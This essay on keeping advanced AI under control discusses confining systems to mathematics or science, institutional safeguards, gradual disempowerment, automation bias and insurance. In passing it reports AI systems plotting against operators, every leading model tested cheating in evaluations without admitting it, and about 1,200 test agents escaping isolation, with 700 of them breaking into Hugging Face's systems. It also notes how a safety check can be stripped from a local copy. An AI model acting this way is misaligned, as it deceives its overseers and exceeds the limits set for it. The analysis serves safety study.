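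Yudkowsky has considered an AI that is a superhuman engineer but worse than a chimpanzee at understanding how others will react to it. He expects it would plot against its operators openly, because it wouldn't realise it had to hide anything. This would warn them, but he fears they would respond by training the AI until the plotting disappeared, and that the training would stop working once the AI took on harder problems. An AI's ignorance of people is therefore more useful to operators who are willing to shut it down than to those who will keep adjusting it until it looks safe.

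### Whether hard problems require general planning

In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated whether a system could solve very hard problems without also becoming dangerously good at planning. Ngo thought it could. Human brains evolved where people had to survive and compete for status, so it isn't surprising that intelligent people often want power. A network that practises only on theorems has no such history, so it might become much better than any person at proofs without having goals about the outside world. It might also lack long-term memory or self-awareness, because nothing in its training rewarded them.

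Yudkowsky replied that nobody could build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He thinks that solving hard problems and taking over the world also have a lot in common, because both involve searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. A mathematician does this when she proves a smaller theorem on the way to a larger one. Human brains evolved to make stone tools and deal with other people, and then turned out to be capable of mathematics. An AI that learned mathematics deeply enough might find other skills similarly easy.

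But he was less worried about mathematics than about other fields. A program might memorise a vast number of shallow patterns and use a separate search, like AlphaZero's, to combine them. He thought this might produce superhuman proofs without general planning, though he wasn't sure. In the same exchange he said he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before any AI could end the world. So although he called the hypothesis a canary, its proof doesn't contradict what he said in 2021.

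Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than abstract problems, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and choose experiments to learn from. He thought an AI that only analysed data, without helping to collect it, would fall between the two. Ngo answered that a system could have a little of this ability without having a lot. If it trained only on experiments that last a few days, it might lose track of what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold, since one language model trained on short passages had coped with passages about ten times as long.

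Later evidence partly supports Ngo. Models that do research mathematics are still poor at long, untidy projects such as running a shop, and in the transfer experiments, training models on formal problems did little to improve their performance on other work. But those models were small, and Yudkowsky's claim concerns far more capable systems. Claude is also a poor test of what an AI would learn from mathematics alone, because its training text is full of people making plans.

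A similar difficulty affects Scientist AI. A good world model should be able to answer questions about which action would be most likely to achieve a given goal. Hubinger, discussing another proposal for AI without agency, points out that answering such questions probably requires some kind of search for the best action. A system that can do this has much of what an agent needs, even if it never acts on the answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scientist can model an agent without being one. That seems right about motives, but the system would still be able to work out how to achieve a goal.

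### Whether the effects stay inside the domain

People act on a confined system's answers, so the protection confinement gives depends on the kind of answer the system produces. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can have a checker examine the proof and then delete it unread. The AI can withhold a proof, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false one, and nobody reads anything it wrote. The drawback is that nobody learns anything from the proof.

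This doesn't work for a program or a drug, because people have to run the program or make the drug to benefit from it. Engineers could check AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule because it was short, but nobody could read a program as long as Alpöge's proof, and tests can miss faults.

Hubinger adds that a model that reasons only about its permitted subjects could still create other models without that restriction. For example, a company might ask a STEM AI for a better learning algorithm and then train the resulting system on human writing. The new system could have a detailed model of people even though the STEM AI had none. He suggests either preventing the STEM AI from searching for ways to achieve goals at all, or ensuring that it considers only its current answer and not the later consequences, but says it is unclear which would be right.

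In 2026, AI agents given bounded tasks in tests acted on real systems outside those tests. A task description therefore doesn't keep an agent within the task, and developers need controls outside the model to enforce the limits they intend.

### Whether a confined system is useful enough

Hubinger is fairly optimistic about the economics of STEM AI, and thinks advances in fields such as protein folding and nanotechnology could be worth more than anything another kind of AI would produce. Kumar and Garrabrant are less sure, because somebody has to turn what people want into an exact problem that doesn't mention people. This is difficult even for their transit system, because its purpose is to carry passengers.

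Yudkowsky sets a much higher standard because he thinks that whoever first builds very powerful AI will have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous version. He told Ngo that if a machine-checkable proof could achieve this, finding it would be the obvious research priority, but he knows of no such theorem. A drug company doesn't need its AI to meet this standard, so a confined system could be well worth buying without protecting the world from dangerous AI built by others.

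The more useful scientific problems are also more dangerous to solve. A system that can design a medicine can probably help design a poison, and its users may have the knowledge of people that it lacks. An AI with no model of people would be a poor judge of suspicious requests because it would have no concept of murder, so someone else would have to decide which problems it may solve.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, requires thinking about people. Hubinger notes that STEM AI is therefore the only one of his 11 proposals that can't help with it. STEM AI could speed up the technology for building advanced AI while leaving human researchers to make that AI safe. He suggests using it on problems that might help indirectly, such as simulating a human brain, but doubts how far this would work. Scientist AI could help more, because it could study both people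 and other AI systems.

### Whether users keep it confined

Connecting a theorem-proving language model to email or a payment account takes no retraining, and many customers would pay more for the connected version. A firm that refused to sell that version could lose those customers to a competitor.

Limits on what a system knows are harder to undo than limits on what it can access. Giving AlphaZero an email account would achieve nothing, because it can't read. To turn a STEM AI into an office assistant, a company would have to train it on a large amount of human writing, which takes time and money. That would stop a careless customer, but not a company with plenty of computing power and a reason to do it.

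Scientist AI would be easier to convert into an agent. A user could write a short program that asks it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. The program and the Scientist AI would together behave like an agent, even though neither is one alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of the system to withhold harmful answers. This could work well if the developer runs the system and customers reach it over the internet, but somebody with their own copy could remove the check.

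The table compares the limits developers can choose.

| What developers limit | Protection | How it can fail | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (STEM AI) | The system is bad at deceiving people and hard to turn into a general assistant | It learns about people later, or designs a system that does | High: no ordinary language, and no work that depends on what people want |
| Agency (Scientist AI) | The system has no goals to pursue | Hidden goals develop, or users carry out its answers automatically | Moderate: people or other systems have to act |
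| Output (a proof that only a checker reads) | People learn only that the theorem is true | Somebody reads the proof or runs the code | Very high outside mathematics |
| Task (a language model that someone has told to prove theorems) | Little, unless other software enforces the limit | That software has a fault, or a user assigns a different task | Low: the same model can do other work |

Limiting a system's agency would be the best trade-off if it worked, because the system could still answer questions about medicine, politics or AI itself. But it is an open question whether a very capable system can find the best way to achieve a goal without developing goals of its own. Deleting proofs unread is much less ambitious, and it is the only strong protection in the table that companies could use with their existing language models.

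## Whether AI embedded in institutions is easier or harder to control

Most companies and governments will want AI that can pay bills, assess patients and decide claims, not just prove theorems. Such a system can do more harm than one confined to abstract domains, but auditors, regulators and courts can also correct it. People disagree about whether these institutions will keep control of AI or come to depend on it so heavily that they can't switch it off.

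### Limiting power instead of capability

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear that AI systems will become more capable, that this will give them more power to change their surroundings, and that people will then lose control of them. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing. They say people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, and so concentrate on making its aims match human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more promising to control how much power a system gets.

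Suppose a company uses an AI to pay its bills. It could control the AI in several ways:

- Audits test the AI on old invoices before it handles new ones, and again every few months.
- Limited permissions let it pay approved suppliers but not add a supplier.
- A circuit breaker stops all payments if the total for an hour is unusually high.
- Liability makes the company pay for the AI's mistakes, so it has a reason to buy the other controls.
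- Market discipline punishes a company whose AI keeps making mistakes, because suppliers and customers leave.

None of these controls requires the AI to have good intentions or a person to approve every payment. Having a person approve every payment would remove most of the benefit of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a company that tried it would end up with a reviewer who approves everything without looking, or would lose business to a less careful competitor.

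Slow deployment makes these controls more effective because people can find faults while the stakes are low. Suppose the AI gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. A trial of 5,000 payments would almost certainly reveal the problem, and only about five payments would be wrong. If thousands of companies adopted the AI at once and it made 10 million payments a day, it would make about 10,000 mistakes on the first day. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, which is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

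A trial is much less informative if the AI behaves differently during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with better tests, partly by using AI to detect it. The problem already affects current systems. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations, and none reliably admitted it.

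Perez, a law professor, also describes a case in which limited permissions failed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Of these, 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

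Hugging Face's response supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside defences can work even when an AI's aims are wrong. But the escape counts against their claim that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", because OpenAI's limits failed even though it knows more about its own models than almost any customer would.

Slow deployment also does little against attackers, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For this risk they rely on stronger defences, such as better software security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Their original argument excludes military AI.

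### Gradual disempowerment

Even if nobody misuses AI and every system does as its owner asks, people could still lose control of their institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this possibility roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting. They also influence them simply because the institutions need human work and cooperation.
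3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue it more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
6. People could eventually be unable to influence important decisions or even meet their basic needs.

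A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. It has a reason to educate its citizens, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. It must also avoid angering too many of them, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, the government would lose much less by ignoring citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people.

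Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving people the money, could make the political problem worse, because people would then depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for taxes.

Competition alone could drive gradual disempowerment, without any AI seeking power. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a trading program that earns more than a human trader, although even its creators can't explain how. Firms that refuse to use such programs lose money to firms that do. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect competition to weaken close human supervision, but they think market discipline will preserve other controls because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. This is a good answer to the risk of unreliable AI, but it doesn't help much with gradual disempowerment, where AI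 may be reliable and profitable and still leave most people with less influence.

The argument requires AI to replace a very large share of human work, which it is far from doing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. It is also doubtful that people always lose political influence when they stop working. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments try hard to please them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich from oil.

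Kulveit and colleagues can reply that Norway still needs human officials, police and soldiers, and that its pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. No country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone. Rentier states make the argument plausible, but they are weak evidence that disempowerment would be permanent or worldwide.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Slow change gives people time to notice a problem, but they may come to depend on the technology in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He mentions a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most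 serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads. Decades later people knew about traffic deaths and pollution, but by then they had built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car.

The dilemma explains how Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the early years of a deployment and Kulveit and colleagues about the later ones. The outcome depends on whether an institution discovers an AI's faults before losing the ability to work without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation may keep the legal right and the technical means to switch off an AI but have no workable alternative to it. Backup systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over would make the AI easier to stop.

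Staff can quite quickly lose the skills they need to work without AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in only 22.4 per cent. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But it is one of the few direct measurements of what happens when people who are used to AI have to work without it.

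Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the same problem among people who supervise AI agents. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more reliably a machine works, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared when it fails. Agents also ask for approval so often that users stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues review other people's studies and do not measure these effects themselves.

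There is much less evidence about how hard it is to withdraw an AI from a whole organisation. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. This shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model quickly, but Fable 5 had been public for just three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that a hospital had used to keep its records for five years.

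### The Flash Crash

The people who run financial markets had to learn how to stop automated systems long before language models existed. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report, American regulators at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash largely to one investment firm's attempt to sell $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at an agreed price. The firm's program sold in proportion to the market's trading volume, regardless of price.

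Other automated traders bought these contracts and rapidly sold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together kept only about 200. This raised trading volume, so the original program sold even faster. Each program was following its instructions, and the crash came from how they interacted. An audit of any one of them could easily have missed the danger.

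A circuit breaker at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and began to recover. Many shares had no circuit breaker, and some briefly sold for a cent. In response, regulators required trading in a share to pause for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, and they later refined this rule.

The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a simple automatic control worked without anyone having to understand the programs. It also fits Collingridge's account, because automated trading was already a large part of the market by 2010 and regulators added controls to it without trying to remove it. Those controls could also cause problems. On one day in August 2015, American markets paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what some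 funds were worth.

Markets are unusually easy to pause. Trades go through a small number of exchanges, a short delay does little harm, and exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, as they did with more than 20,000 in 2010. A hospital can't undo an operation, and there may be no single place to stop an AI agent that has copied itself to other computers.

### Whether supervisors catch AI's errors

Many safety rules rely on a person to notice when an AI is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand, override and stop them. The Act also requires organisations to give this job to trained staff with enough authority. The EU has postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

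People often accept a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

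| Experience | Correct suggestion (per cent) | Wrong suggestion (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Human review still helps, but much less than the radiologists' skill would suggest. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. If supervisors were right about 80 per cent of the time whatever the AI suggested, they would miss the AI's error in only 0.4 per cent of all cases. With the error rates in the table, they would miss it in between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent.

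Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* discusses one in which correct AI advice greatly helped 223 health professionals, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An office that wants its staff to catch errors should therefore make it as easy to reject an AI's decision as to accept it.

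Automation bias may be weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts doing their usual kind of work. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's report beforehand wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the report, though the trial doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

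Real work can also make supervision harder, because errors can be rarer than in an experiment. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had many chances to become suspicious. A supervisor whose AI fails once in 1,000 cases may go weeks without seeing an error. Experts with time and a personal stake probably catch more mistakes than the laboratory results imply, but it would be unwise to assume they catch most of them.

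### One model in two institutions

How hard an AI is to control depends a great deal on who uses it. Suppose a mathematics research group uses a language model to suggest proofs, and a government benefits agency uses the same model to decide claims.

| Question | Research group | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it? | The head of the group, at once | The agency's head, a minister or a court, perhaps after a long dispute |
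| What does stopping cost? | Slower research | Late payments to people who need the money |
| Who notices errors? | A proof checker, the researchers and anyone who uses the result | Mainly people whose claims it wrongly refused, if they know how to appeal |
| Who answers for errors? | The authors of the paper | Legally the agency, though it may blame the employee who approved the decision |

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims a week and once had 200 caseworkers, who decided 50 each. The AI now decides 8,000 claims, and the agency has kept only 40 caseworkers for the rest. The agency discovers that the AI wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the claims it decides. Leaving it on harms 160 people a week, but switching it off would add 8,000 claims to the backlog each week. If new caseworkers take six months to hire and train, the backlog would reach about 208,000 claims. The agency might reasonably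 decide to keep using a system it knows is faulty.

The agency could have avoided much of this by keeping more caseworkers and having them decide every claim without the AI for one week every few months. This would have kept the caseworkers in practice and shown how long the agency could manage without the AI. But it would also have reduced the savings that made the AI attractive, so the agency would probably have done it only if a law or an auditor required it.

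Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated calculation and not modern AI, shows how slow a government can be to stop a faulty system. The scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes from their annual tax records and demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people. Recipients and their lawyers had been complaining publicly since early 2017, but the government kept relying on these estimates alone until November 2019. In 2020 it agreed to repay about A$720 million.

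Large institutions also make it easier to lose track of who is responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an Indian ration shop where no identifiable person was effectively responsible when Aadhaar, the national identity system, denied someone food. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the opposite risk, citing the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent.

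Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI, looking for cases where someone stopped the system. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody did. When the harm was economic or social, as with biased risk scores, somebody could often have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means to intervene were more often missing. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because a fraud or fake video can do its damage before anyone has a chance to stop it. But the pattern suggests that the benefits agency mainly needs to give someone clear authority to switch off the AI, while the maker of an agent also needs to build a reliable way to switch it off.

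### Compulsory insurance

Hanson's proposal to make AI companies carry $100 billion of liability insurance would leave insurers to judge the danger. If they thought a disaster of that size had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss would be $10 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. At 1 in 100 it would be $1 billion, and at 1 in 5, $20 billion. Insurers would charge more than the expected loss because one claim could ruin them. They would also have a reason to demand audits, limited permissions and reliable off switches, and to offer discounts for them.

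Insurers would still need to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates have no solid basis because there are no similar past events to count. An insurer would lose money if it guessed too low, but it would have no better evidence than anyone else. Insurers might also lack the money to offer $100 billion of cover. American nuclear power companies together cover only about $16 billion for a single accident, and the law limits their liability beyond that. A $100 billion requirement might therefore stop AI development even if insurers thought the risk was small.

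The premium would also not reflect the worst outcomes. An insurer that owes at most $100 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster of that size from one ten times worse, and nobody would be left to make a claim after human extinction. Hanson suggests the required cover might increase as more dangerous scenarios come closer, which would help with the first problem. Insurance could still reduce the risk of extinction if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent larger ones.

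Insurance would do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, because the loss doesn't happen on a particular date and no single company is to blame. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it instead, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Governments could start collecting these figures now, while they are low and changing course is still easy.
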